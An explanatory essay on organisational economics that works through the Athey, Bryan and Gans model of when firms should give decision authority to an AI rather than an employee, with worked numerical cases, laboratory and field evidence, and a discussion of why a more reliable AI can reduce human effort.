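# When an AI's better-aligned decisions justify taking authority away from people in organisations

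## The question and the ideas it rests on

Whether people or artificial intelligence (AI) should have the authority to make a decision is a problem in organisational economics, which studies how firms and other bodies divide up work, information and the right to decide. The problem arises wherever an organisation could let either an employee or an AI system make the final choice, such as whom to hire, which account to audit for fraud or which road to take. The employee's aims often differ somewhat from the organisation's. The AI may follow the organisation's aims more closely, but it works only from the data it has, and the employee may know something that the data leave out. The employee may also stop gathering such information once the AI makes the decision.

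Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled this problem formally in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Older theories of who should hold decision rights help only partly. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most of them predate modern AI and do not consider a decision-maker that is a statistical model.

Athey and colleagues consider two imagined cases. In the first, a long-haul truck can drive itself. A human driver may want to speed on the highway or detour to have lunch with a friend, and the AI has no such reason to detour. But the driver may cope better when construction has changed the street layout in a way the AI has never encountered. In the second, an AI filters job applicants. A hiring manager may want to discriminate by race or gender, and the AI could prevent this. But the manager may also notice things about an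 applicant that aren't on a CV.

In both cases the same person has both the unwanted preference and the useful knowledge, and the firm cannot easily use the knowledge without also getting the preference. If the AI always made the choice the firm would want, whatever new facts turned up, the firm should ignore the person, as Athey and colleagues say. The question arises only because the AI makes mistakes. Its training may have biased it, or the relevant fact may never have been recorded as data.

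### Whose aims count

In economics, the principal is the party whose aims a decision should serve, which in a firm means the owners or top management. The agent is the employee who might make the decision, and whose aims partly differ from the principal's. The term does not refer here to the AI that might make the decision instead. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), whose model Athey and colleagues adapted, lists as examples a board and its management, a chief executive and a division manager, and a thesis adviser and a student.

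A decision-maker is aligned with the principal to the extent that its choices match what the principal would choose with the same information. Holding information constant separates poor alignment from ignorance. An AI that misreads the lanes at a roadworks because it had never seen lanes like them may be perfectly aligned but ignorant. A driver who reads the lanes correctly and then turns off towards his friend's town is poorly aligned, even though he has the information he needs. Calling both failures "bad decisions" would hide this difference, which the firm has to weigh.

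In the basic version of their model, Athey and colleagues assume that the AI is fully aligned, meaning that once it has learned what the options are worth, it picks the one the principal likes best. Real systems can fall short of this without anybody intending it. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe a developer, Ted, who builds a résumé screener and removes race from the training data because he wants it to be free of racial bias. The system soon learns to use names, addresses and educational institutions instead, and reproduces the bias in the old hiring decisions. Ted would presumably not have ranked the applicants that way himself, so the screener is not aligned even with the person who built it.

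Ted's problem is what Korinek and Balwit call a failure of direct alignment, which concerns only whether a system pursues its operator's goals. They distinguish this from social alignment, which considers the welfare of everyone the system affects. The difference between the two is externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and are not compensated. One of their examples is unfair discrimination against job applicants.

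When economists say that an AI is "better aligned" than an employee, they mean only that it is closer to the principal's aims. This is easy to miss in the hiring example, because the firm wants to stop discrimination and so, broadly, does society. Suppose instead that the owners would rather not hire women who might have children. An AI that follows their wishes will discriminate, while a manager who quietly disregards them will be worse aligned but much better for those applicants. Similarly, in the truck example, an owner who cares a great deal about delivery times and little about other road users would consider a speeding AI very well aligned.

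The case for letting the better-aligned AI decide gives the principal a reason to welcome the change, but it does not yet give one to others it affects, such as the applicant or the driver in the next lane. Korinek and Balwit seek direct alignment mainly through more robust implementation. They seek social alignment through governance, which includes enforcing existing norms on those who build and run the systems and designing new norms for the systems themselves.

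### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart often doesn't show who actually makes the decisions. Aghion and Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal powers over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

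Formal and real authority can differ because a superior and her subordinate have different information. A superior with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, she will let his proposal stand, because without his information she might well pick something worse. He then has real authority without the formal right. Overwork has a similar effect. A manager with too many matters to look into each one ends up endorsing projects that she would have turned down with more time.

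Real authority can shift in either direction between a manager and an AI. A manager who approves an AI's ranking of several hundred applicants without opening a file has given the AI real authority, even if the decision is formally his. Conversely, an AI with the formal right to choose may have only the manager's report to rely on in an unusual case, and then the manager effectively chooses. How much he can pass on to the AI depends partly on what kind of information he has. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which the other party cannot verify and must treat as a suggestion. A professional certificate is hard information, while an impression that a candidate would calm a quarrelsome team is soft and also difficult to record as data.

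Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial language models. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. He adds that the firm usually buys the system from a vendor that has already trained it towards values of the vendor's choosing. The firm can change its prompts and workflow but cannot undo that training. The organisation therefore delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has set, which Park calls "stacked delegation". If he is right, a firm that adopts an AI to escape its managers' private aims may take on the vendor's aims instead.

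### Three ways to arrange the decision

An organisation can give the AI the final decision and let the person report what they know. The self-driving truck was a stylised case in 2020, but such trucks now run on public roads under roughly this arrangement. Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving systems, employs remote assistance specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania. They work in offices rather than in the cab and respond to a truck's requests for help, for instance at an unusual road closure. Aurora (2026) explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that these specialists can offer information or advice but cannot drive the truck. The driving system stays in control and acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so.

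An organisation can also have the AI advise and leave the final decision with a person. Writing for Stanford's business school about the model, Miller (2020) gives the example of systems that review and rank loan or job applications but make no lending or hiring decisions. The manager can follow the ranking or override it by deciding differently. This lets both the manager's knowledge and his preferences affect the decision, including any preference for hiring people who resemble him.

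The AI can also decide alone, with no person reporting or overriding. A spam filter that deletes messages unseen is a pure case, but large decisions of this type are harder to find than one might expect. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes trucks with no driver or safety operator behind the wheel, running on a network of ten routes across the southern United States. Remote specialists are still available, so the truck is on its own only when it needs no help or when help fails to come. According to Aurora, if a specialist does not respond, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

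Whether an AI receives a person's reports or works alone, it makes the final decision, but the difference matters a good deal to the organisation. While the person can still report, the firm relies on him to have useful information and needs to motivate him to keep looking for it. Once the firm removes him, it gives up that information and has no one to motivate, so only the AI's own reliability and alignment matter.

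### What people learn, and when

"Looking" here means investigating the case at hand. The hiring manager rereads an application or calls a former employer. The driver slows down and works out where the temporary lanes lead. This takes time and attention, which economists call effort, and they learn about this particular applicant or stretch of road.

People also develop expertise over years. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe it as knowledge that comes from experience and training, provided that the experience brings immediate and accurate feedback. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) likewise ties sound intuition to a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. A driver gets such feedback at every bend, while a hiring manager gets less because he seldom hears how rejected applicants would have done. Much expertise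 is also tacit, meaning that people who have it cannot fully put it into words. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats working alongside an expert as the way novices acquire this tacit knowledge.

The model of Athey and colleagues contains a single decision and covers only the investigation of that case. The person chooses how much effort to put into investigating, somebody picks an option, and nothing carries over to the next case. The model therefore has no direct implication for how good the firm's managers will be in ten years.

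The same activity often builds both knowledge of a particular case and general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people whose effort gives them private knowledge of their own circumstances and also adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a plain-language version of that paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs to understand stocks, bonds and the economy as well as his own tolerance for risk, and usually learns about them together. Both concern the knowledge of a whole society, but something similar plausibly happens inside a firm. A manager who stops reading applications closely immediately knows less about the current candidates. After some years he may also be a worse judge of candidates in general, and it would be hard to trace the decline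 to any one decision.

### Why a test of accuracy does not settle it

A natural way to choose between the manager and the AI would be to give both the same hundred past applications, compare how their picks turned out, and let the one with the better results decide from now on.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. A manager can correctly judge who the best candidate is and still hire someone else, so the contest should score choices by the principal's aims, not just score predictions. The harder part is that the manager's past record reflects the care he took when the decision was his, and he may behave differently once he loses that authority.

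In the 2020 model, the organisation first assigns authority to the person or the AI. The person then decides how hard to investigate, so the assignment can affect that effort. Whichever of them lacks authority reports some or all of its findings, and the other makes the decision. If the AI's answer will prevail whenever it has one, an afternoon spent phoning former employers helps the manager only when the AI has none. Athey and colleagues call the danger falling "asleep at the wheel". Aghion and Tirole had made the same argument about human bosses two decades earlier: an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to become informed, but the principal gives up control to get that initiative.

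The organisation has to compare an arrangement in which the AI decides, using whatever information the manager still bothers to find, with one in which the manager decides, guided by the AI's advice and his own preferences. Even if the AI would judge the hundred applications better, the second arrangement could still serve the principal better. Athey told Miller that a firm might leave people in charge even where the AI can decide better, "because that motivates them to pay attention". An employer who lets an unbiased AI overrule a biased manager removes much of the discrimination, but the manager loses motivation and may no longer discover what the CV omits.

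One might object that a firm has more direct ways to encourage attention than granting authority, such as paying for it, inspecting the manager's notes, or dismissing people who skim. Some people also need no such incentive. A driver sitting in the cab has his own safety to think of, whoever chose the route. Both papers deliberately leave most of this aside. Aghion and Tirole assume in their basic model that the agent does not respond to money, though they relax this later, and Athey and colleagues consider only the allocation of authority while acknowledging that incentives and job design matter too. The objection has force where a firm can see whether somebody has looked properly and can reward him for it. It is much weaker where the job is to notice something nobody else knew was there, because a manager who looked and found nothing will submit the same report as one who never looked.

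## How losing authority changes what people learn

If a firm cannot tell whether a manager who found nothing actually looked for information, it cannot reward him directly for looking and needs another way to motivate him. One way is to let him make the decision. Using a model simple enough to solve by hand, Athey and colleagues work out when that motivation is worth more to the firm than the AI's better-aligned choices.

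### The options and the order of events

The decision is a choice among several options, or projects, that look alike until somebody investigates. The principal's favourite gives the principal a benefit of B and the agent βb, while the agent's favourite gives the agent b and the principal αB. The congruence parameters α and β are therefore the fractions of their full benefit that the principal and the agent, respectively, keep when the other has its way. Both are above 0 and at most 1.

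If a hiring manager's first choice is a former colleague who would do the job nearly as well as the best applicant, α is close to 1. If the manager would also hate working with the best applicant, β is low. The two numbers can differ widely, and the answer depends on how they differ.

Some other options are so bad for both parties that neither would ever choose without information. A decision-maker who has learned nothing therefore takes a neutral option that makes no one better or worse off, such as leaving the post unfilled.

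Events run in this order:

1. The organisation gives formal authority to the agent ("human authority") or to the AI ("AI authority").
2. The agent chooses his effort e, which is also the probability that he learns what the options are worth. Effort costs him g(e), and each further bit costs more than the last. The AI learns what the options are worth with probability E, its reliability, at no extra cost.
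3. Whoever lacks authority reports to whoever has it. The report may leave things out, but the other side can verify everything in it.
4. The holder of authority chooses.

A manager without authority who has learned everything can report selectively, so he will mention only his favourite. An AI that has learned nothing then accepts it, since the payoff αB is better than leaving the post empty. Likewise, a manager who has authority but no information accepts the principal's favourite from the AI, since the payoff βb is better than nothing. This exchange can break down when the side receiving a report cannot verify it.

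In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a human boss has the role that the AI has here. Investigating takes her effort, and she does less of it once she has handed the decision over. An AI remains just as reliable when somebody else decides. An organisation that leaves the decision with its manager can therefore still fall back on an equally reliable AI, though it saves no search effort by doing so.

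### What each arrangement pays

Four things can happen, depending on who has learned what the options are worth.

| Who has learned | Choice under human authority | Choice under AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Agent's favourite | Principal's favourite |
| Only the agent | Agent's favourite | Agent's favourite |
| Only the AI | Principal's favourite | Principal's favourite |
| Neither | Neutral option | Neutral option |

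Authority changes the choice only when both have learned, which happens with probability eE. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected payoffs:

- Principal, human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Principal, AI authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Agent, human authority: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)
- Agent, AI authority: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

If the agent put in the same effort e either way, the principal would gain eE(1 − α)B by giving the AI authority, which is never negative. So in this model, the only reason to keep human authority is its effect on effort.

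### Why effort falls

The agent raises his effort until a little more of it would cost him as much as it brings in. Under human authority, learning gets him b. If he fails to learn, he still has the AI to fall back on, and the fallback is worth Eβb to him on average. Learning therefore gains him (1 − Eβ)b. Under AI authority his findings matter only when the AI has none, which happens with probability 1 − E, and then they gain him b. Writing g′(e) for the cost of a little more effort, the two conditions are:

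(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) under human authority

(1 − E)b = g′(e) under AI authority

Since β is at most 1, the reward for effort is at least as large under human authority as under AI authority. The difference is E(1 − β)b, which is how often the AI has an answer multiplied by how much the manager loses when that answer prevails. This difference does not depend on pride or boredom. A manager who would be just as happy with the AI's choice (β = 1) works equally hard under both arrangements.

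A reliable AI also reduces the manager's effort under human authority, because he has less reason to fear finding nothing. The effect is smaller than under AI authority, because a rise in E lowers his reward for effort by βb per unit rather than b.

The argument applies to work that requires finding something out. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for offences such as embezzlement or tax cheating, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. A truck driver likewise knows beforehand that speeding is wrong, so an AI that caps his speed should not reduce his initiative. Finding a route through streets changed by construction is different, because nobody could have told him in advance what to look for.

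### When the AI should always decide

The principal's payoff under human authority can also be written as EB + e(α − E)B. The first term is the payoff the AI would bring if the agent made no effort. The second is what the agent's effort adds, and its sign depends on whether α is larger than E.

When the manager has authority, his effort to learn adds nothing for the firm if E equals α and does harm if E is higher. This is because a manager who has learned gives the firm α of its best payoff, while one who has learned nothing falls back on the AI, which gives the firm E of it on average. If α is 0.7 and E is 0.75, the firm does better if he stays ignorant, so it would be odd to give him authority to make him learn. Under AI authority, the firm gets EB plus whatever he contributes when the AI has no answer. The AI should therefore decide whenever E ≥ α, whatever form the cost of effort takes.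 Aghion and Tirole made the same point about a well-informed boss in a footnote.

Below that level there is a real trade-off. Write e_H for effort under human authority and e_AI for effort under AI authority. Subtracting the principal's payoff under human authority from her payoff under AI authority leaves

e_AI·E(1 − α)B − (α − E)(e_H − e_AI)B

The first part is the gain in control in cases where the agent and the AI have both learned and the AI's choice prevails. The second is the loss of knowledge in cases the agent would have solved if the decision had been his.

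To go further one needs a particular cost of effort. The simplest is g(e) = e²/2, for which g′(e) is just e. Effort is then (1 − Eβ)b under human authority and (1 − E)b under AI authority. (This requires b to be no larger than 1, so that effort remains a probability.) Putting these efforts into the principal's payoffs, AI authority is better when

α(1 − E)² ≥ (α − E)(1 − Eβ)

Multiplying out, cancelling α from both sides and dividing by E gives

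1 − 2α + αβ + E(α − β) ≥ 0

The stakes B and b have dropped out, so the answer depends only on the two congruence parameters and the AI's reliability.

For human authority to be the better choice, the left side has to be negative. This requires a high α, because −2α is the only term that lowers the sum much, and a low β, because αβ raises it. The person should decide only when the organisation loses little from his favourite option and he loses a lot from the organisation's. If the AI is very unreliable (E close to 0), α must exceed 1/(2 − β), which is two thirds when β is 0.5 and about 0.91 when β is 0.9.

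If α and β are equal, the left side becomes (1 − α)², which is never negative, so the AI should decide at every level of reliability. This equality can arise from a simple story. Aghion and Tirole assume that only two projects are worth considering, that each party gets something from just one of them, and that α is the chance that both want the same one. In that story, with this cost of effort, giving people authority never motivates them enough to make up for the loss of control.

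High alignment alone does not justify letting an employee keep his authority. If he is also content with what the firm wants, he has little reason to work harder for the right to choose something else, and the firm may as well let the AI decide.

### A worked case

In this example, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = B = 1. The manager's favourite applicant is worth 90% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, while the firm's favourite is worth only half as much to the manager as his own. The AI's reliability is 0.6.

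| | Human authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Manager's favourite gets the job | 70% | 16% |
| Firm's favourite gets the job | 18% | 60% |
| Nobody gets the job | 12% | 24% |
| Firm's expected payoff | 0.81 | 0.744 |

When a manager has authority, the firm gets the applicant it wants most in fewer than one case in five, but it still does better than when the AI has authority. It leaves the post empty half as often, and the manager's favourite is nearly as good for the firm as its own. Giving the AI authority produces a gain of 0.024 from greater control, but a loss of 0.09 from reduced knowledge.

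A firm that relied on the manager's past record would see an effort of 0.7 and so expect 0.852 from giving the AI authority. It would actually get 0.744.

The two arrangements do equally well when the AI's reliability, E, is 0.875, and above that the AI should decide. At that point, the manager's effort is 0.5625 under human authority but only 0.125 under AI authority, so he almost stops looking for answers once the AI takes over. This does little harm because the AI already has an answer in seven out of eight cases.

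Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 makes AI authority the better choice for the firm at E = 0.6. The manager now minds the firm's choice much less, and his effort under human authority drops to 0.46. The firm's payoff under human authority falls to 0.738, just below the 0.744 it gets under AI authority.

The manager prefers to decide, because with β at 0.5 his payoff, net of effort, is 0.545 under human authority and 0.38 under AI authority. Athey and colleagues assume that he stays in the job regardless. Aghion and Tirole consider the case where the firm has to keep him willing to stay, and compare what authority is worth to each side when both are informed. It is worth B(1 − α) to the firm, or 0.1 here, and b(1 − β) to the manager, or 0.5. Where pay has to make up for lost authority, this difference is a further reason to let him decide, and it depends on the same combination of high α and low β.

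The case also assumes that the manager has to investigate to find his own favourite option. Sometimes he already knows it, as when a truck driver wants to make a detour for lunch with a friend. Aghion and Tirole show that authority can then reduce effort instead of increasing it. Suppose the detour is worth 0.8 to the driver and harms the firm. With authority, he gains only 0.2 from finding anything better, so his effort is 0.2, compared with 0.4 under an AI that would refuse the detour. Their remedy is for the firm to forbid such options beforehand and let people choose freely among the rest.

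### An error in the working paper

Athey and colleagues also give a more general cost of effort, e^(1 + γ)/(1 + γ), which equals e²/2 when γ = 1. A higher γ makes effort respond less to rewards. Their two effort conditions imply that the ratio of effort under human authority to effort under AI authority should be ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ), but the January 2020 working paper gives it as ((1 − E)/(1 − Eβ))^γ.

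The printed ratio can never be above 1, although the paper has just shown that effort is at least as high under human authority. At γ = 1 it would also imply that the AI should make every decision, which contradicts the worked case. The error affects the paper's conclusion that the AI should decide so long as γ is not too high. With the corrected ratio, AI authority is instead favoured when γ is high, because effort then hardly responds and the firm loses little by taking the decision away. With the numbers above and E = 0.6, the AI should decide once γ passes roughly 3.1.

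Athey and colleagues make the same general claims in the abstracts of the working paper and the version published later in 2020, and those claims do not depend on this formula.

### Evidence from a laboratory

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested Aghion and Tirole's version on 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent in each pair saw 36 cards on a screen. One face-up card paid both 10 points. Among the hidden cards, one paid the principal 40 and another paid the agent 40. Each of these two cards paid the other party 20 or 35, depending on the treatment. The rest paid nothing. The principal could keep the right to choose a card or give it to the agent permanently. Each then bought a probability of seeing all the cards, and the one without the right to choose recommended a card.

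People used authority much as the model predicts. Principals who kept control and had seen the cards always chose the option they preferred, and agents who were given control did so in 97.3% of cases.

Losing authority reduced search effort, as the model predicted, but by more than expected. The model predicted that people without authority would choose an effort of 25 to 35 out of 100. Between 30% and 50% of them, depending on the treatment, chose zero, even though a small effort cost next to nothing. People with authority searched harder than predicted, and their effort did not fall to the predicted level with practice. Fehr and colleagues think regret explains much of this. Someone who pays to see the cards and then watches the other party choose differently wishes he had saved the money.

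If people react to an AI in the same way, the effort conditions understate the harm of taking authority from them. In the worked case, a manager who gave up entirely under AI authority would leave the firm with 0.6 instead of 0.744, and human authority would remain the better choice until E reached 0.9. But people may not react the same way. The participants were students, overruled by other students in sessions that typically lasted about an hour, and being overruled by a machine may upset people less, or more. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a related prediction, that people make less effort as their AI improves, on 181 professional recruiters.

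Principals in the laboratory were also reluctant to give up authority. They handed it over in only about 40% of the cases where doing so would have earned them more, and being overruled once made them less likely to hand it over again. An owner who thinks of the AI as an extension of herself might be similarly reluctant to give an employee final authority over it, though nobody in this experiment faced that choice.

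In one treatment, α and β were each about 0.83 after subtracting the 10 points that both parties could have without searching. Because the two are equal, the formula above implies that an AI in the boss's place should decide. For the human principals, the model predicted a small gain from delegating, 24.0 points against 23.3. Part of a human boss's gain from delegating comes from no longer spending points on search, a saving that doesn't arise with an AI that searches at no cost.

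### What the assumptions do

The model has no bonuses. Aghion and Tirole add one to their version, paid whenever the firm gets its best outcome. A modest bonus makes the agent search harder, but he still proposes his own favourite. Once the bonus is large enough to make up for what he loses by passing over his own favourite, he proposes the principal's. He and the AI would then choose the same thing, and his reward for effort would be the same under either arrangement, so it would no longer matter who has authority.

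Such a bonus can be expensive because it depends on results, so the firm also pays it when the AI found the best option without help. In the worked case, the firm's favourite is worth 0.5 less to the manager than his own. If he values a unit of money as much as a unit of this private benefit, the bonus must be at least 0.5, which is half of what the firm stood to gain. If the firm's stake were ten times the manager's, the same bonus would be a twentieth of the gain. The absence of bonuses therefore matters most where the manager's private stake is small compared with the firm's and the results are easy to measure.

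Results are often hard to measure in the cases where initiative matters. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler on General Electric in the 1980s. Its corporate office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and otherwise left them mostly alone. It was far more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where new products and uncertain outcomes made bonuses hard to design.

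**Known reliability.** Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows the AI's reliability, E. The manager's effort depends on how reliable he thinks the AI is, while the firm's payoff also depends on its actual reliability. Suppose E is 0.6 and the manager in the worked case believes it is 0.9. Under human authority, his effort falls from 0.7 to 0.55 and the firm's payoff from 0.81 to 0.765. Under AI authority, his effort falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the payoff from 0.744 to 0.636. Overconfidence in the AI therefore does more than twice as much damage when the AI decides, which matters for a firm that oversells a new system to its staff. The firm can also be wrong about E. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* drops the assumption that E is known and lets the AI's authority grow or shrink as evidence about the AI comes in.

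The basic model assumes that an AI never errs once it has learned. It either has the right answer or knows that it has none, and then it gives way. A self-driving truck that misreads roadworks and drives on violates this assumption. Athey and colleagues extend the model to an AI that recommends the firm's favourite option with probability µ and otherwise recommends one worth only a fraction ᾱ of it. The AI's answer is then worth m = µ + (1 − µ)ᾱ on average. When both the AI and the manager have learned, the firm prefers the AI's choice only if m is larger than α, the value to the firm of the manager's favourite. If µ is 0.8, ᾱ is 0.4 and α is 0.9, m is 0.88, which is less than α. The manager is then better aligned than the AI, and he should decide even if authority has no effect on his effort.

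Somebody also has to catch confident errors, and that person has the least reason to look for them when the AI has authority. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects the 2020 result to scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising systems that outpace the people who evaluate them.

The manager decides how hard to search without knowing whether the AI will have an answer. If the AI went first and reported when it had none, he would know when his work was needed. In the worked case, he would then search with full effort whenever the AI found nothing, and AI authority would bring the firm 0.96. Human authority would bring 0.93, because the manager would still spend some effort looking for ways to avoid the AI's good answers. If the AI goes first, it should always decide, provided it can reliably tell when it has failed.

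That seems to me the most fragile part of the case for human authority, or rather it would be if knowledge could always wait.

The model's order of events fits work in which people have to pay attention before anyone knows whether it will matter. A driver who has stopped watching the road cannot recover the last ten seconds, and a manager who skipped the interviews cannot hold them the evening before the appointment. A remote specialist, by contrast, can look at a camera feed when a truck signals for help.

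Authority motivates a manager to learn about a decision only if he believes he will keep that authority. Once he and the AI have both learned about the decision, the firm would like to take it back, and if the decision is made only once, only a binding commitment prevents this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) highlights one solution from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal can credibly promise not to intervene by staying uninformed. A firm gives up this option if its AI records a recommendation in every file, because anyone senior can see what the manager rejected.

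Repeated decisions make another solution possible. Aghion and Tirole sketch a boss who deals with many subordinates and builds a reputation for overruling them only when a proposal would do real harm. If there were only one decision, she would overrule whenever she knew better, and everyone would expect it. Athey and colleagues also let authority depend on what both sides can observe about a case, so a firm could let the AI route trucks on familiar highways and leave streets under construction to the driver. The firm would apply the threshold separately to each kind of decision, using its own α, β and E.

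## Why a more reliable AI can leave the organisation worse off

The comparison of human and AI authority took the AI's reliability, E, as fixed. In practice, a firm can often raise E by buying a better system or spending more on training the one it has. In the second half of their paper, Athey and colleagues show that a more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off, even if the improvement costs nothing. The AI finds the right answer more often, but the manager responds by investigating less, and the firm can lose more from his response than it gains from the better AI.

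### The gain and the loss

Suppose the AI has authority and its reliability rises slightly. In the cases that it newly solves, the firm gets B, where before it got eαB on average from the manager. In the remaining cases, a share 1 − E of the total, the firm still depends on a manager who now works less. The firm's payoff per unit of extra reliability therefore changes by

(1 − eα)B − (fall in effort per unit of E) × α(1 − E)B

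The first part is small when the manager works hard and has aims similar to the firm's, because the AI then mostly replaces good work.

In the worked case, α = 0.9, B = b = 1 and the manager's effort cost is e²/2. Without an AI, he investigates until he is certain to learn what the options are worth, then picks his favourite, and the firm gets 0.90. With an AI of reliability E = 0.6 in charge, his effort drops to 0.4 and the firm gets 0.744, so it would do better to refuse the AI even if it were free. The firm's payoff is lowest, at about 0.72, when E is about 0.44. Putting an AI in charge is better for the firm than having none only when E is above about 0.889.

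Leaving the decision with the manager reduces the loss but does not remove it. With β = 0.5 and the same AI as adviser, the firm gets 0.81. The loss also does not depend on the manager's bias. If α were 1, so that his favourite was worth as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite, putting this AI in charge would still cut the payoff from 1 to 0.76.

### How fragile the result is

These figures describe an unusual manager, because he always learns everything by himself, which leaves an AI little to add. If b is 0.5 instead of 1, he cares half as much about the outcome and, working alone, learns what the options are worth only half the time, so the AI helps a great deal.

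| Manager's stake | No AI | AI decides, E = 0.6 | Manager decides, E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.90 | 0.744 | 0.81 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.672 | 0.705 |

Under AI authority with this cost of effort, each unit of extra reliability changes the firm's payoff by [1 − 2(1 − E)αb]B, which is never negative if αb is at most one half. The firm gets αbB without an AI, so every improvement in the AI helps if the manager working alone brings the firm no more than half of its best possible payoff. If he brings more than half, an AI in charge has to be more reliable than 2 − 1/(αb) for the firm to do better than it would without one.

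The shape of the effort cost matters as much as the manager's stake. Athey and colleagues assume that the last step to certainty is infinitely costly, but in their quadratic example the manager can reach certainty at a finite cost. A cost function that satisfies the assumption can reverse the result. Suppose a manager working alone learns what the options are worth 90% of the time, which gives the firm a payoff of 0.81. With the quadratic cost, putting an AI of reliability 0.6 in charge cuts his effort, measured by his chance of learning what the options are worth, to 0.36 and the firm's payoff to 0.73. If the marginal cost of effort e is instead e/(1 − e), his effort falls only to 0.78 and the firm's payoff rises to 0.88. Under this cost function, a better AI always helps the firm, however much the manager cares about the outcome.

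Athey and colleagues give a general condition that explains the difference. A firm with an AI in charge always gains from more reliability if g′(e)/[g″(e)(1 − e)] is at most 1, where g′ is the cost of a little more effort and g″ is how fast that cost rises. The ratio is large when effort responds strongly to rewards and the manager was already close to certainty. With the quadratic cost, it equals e/(1 − e), which exceeds 1 once effort passes one half. With the other cost, it equals e, which never exceeds 1. Costs that make effort respond more sharply can still cause the firm to lose from more reliability, even when the cost of certainty is infinite. A low α also rules out this loss, because the firm then has little to lose if the manager makes less effort.

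All of this also depends on the manager choosing his effort before he knows whether the AI has an answer. When the AI goes first, the firm in the worked case gets 0.96, which is more than it would get without an AI.

### Why a firm might want a biased AI

Athey and colleagues also consider making the AI's recommendations worse without making them rarer. They return to the AI that sometimes recommends an inferior option and assume that this option can also be worse for the manager than the firm's favourite.

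If the AI has authority, this bias does not change the manager's effort, because his reward for looking is still (1 − E)b. Under human authority, he follows the AI's recommendation when he has learned nothing, so he looks harder the more he would dislike that recommendation. His effort is (1 − Eβ*)b, where β* is the average share of his best payoff that the recommendation gives him.

For example, with α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and E = 0.6 as before, and b = 0.8, the firm gets 0.72 without an AI. An unbiased AI advising the manager raises this to 0.768, although his effort falls from 0.8 to 0.56. If the AI instead always recommends an option worth 0.8 to the firm and only a tenth of his best payoff to the manager, his effort recovers to about 0.75 and the firm gets 0.796. The firm gains from the bias because it lowers the manager's fallback payoff by 40% of his best payoff, but lowers the firm's by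 only 20% of its best payoff.

This remedy is hard to apply because the firm has to find options that annoy the manager much more than they harm the firm. The manager has to know that the AI will recommend them, and he has to keep accepting those recommendations when he has found nothing himself. Sometimes the firm can simply go without an AI. With b = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, no biased AI could bring the firm more than the 0.90 it gets with no AI at all.

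### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have authority and whether the firm would want the system to perform better.

| Type | Who decides | What the firm wants | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | Better performance | A highly reliable, largely unbiased AI is available |
| Augmentation AI | Person | Better performance | The AI is weak, the person's aims are close to the firm's, and effort reacts little to the AI |
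| Unreliable AI | AI | Lower reliability than it could have | The AI is fairly strong, the person's aims are far from the firm's, and effort reacts strongly |
| Antagonistic AI | Person | Recommendations the person dislikes | The AI is weak, the person's aims are close to the firm's, and effort reacts strongly |

They suggest that the type of AI affects what data the firm should train it on. Replacement AI may need data from repeated experiments, while records of past human decisions are less of a problem for augmentation AI. A firm might do without extensive training data for an unreliable AI, and it would want data on which outcomes its employees dislike for an antagonistic one.

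The case for unreliable AI is the weakest of the four. Athey and colleagues associate it with employees whose aims are far from the firm's, but under their proposition the firm always wants a better AI when α is low enough, so "far" can only mean moderately far. The case also never arises in their quadratic example, where the firm's payoff either rises throughout as reliability increases or first falls and then rises. The firm there should therefore use the most reliable AI it can get or none. Limiting an AI to middling reliability makes sense only where the manager's effort declines slowly at first and then collapses as reliability increases.

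The working paper links human authority to less reliable AI. It supports this with the expression (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, which it presents as the advantage of AI authority, although the expression compares how much the two arrangements gain from a slightly better AI. With quadratic costs, the conclusion still holds: if the manager should decide at one level of AI reliability, he should also decide at every lower level.

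### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua designed a field experiment to test whether people work less when their AI improves. He registered his predictions in advance and asked the 181 recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*), so each applicant had a true score, but it was not obvious from the application. He gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm whose quality varied.

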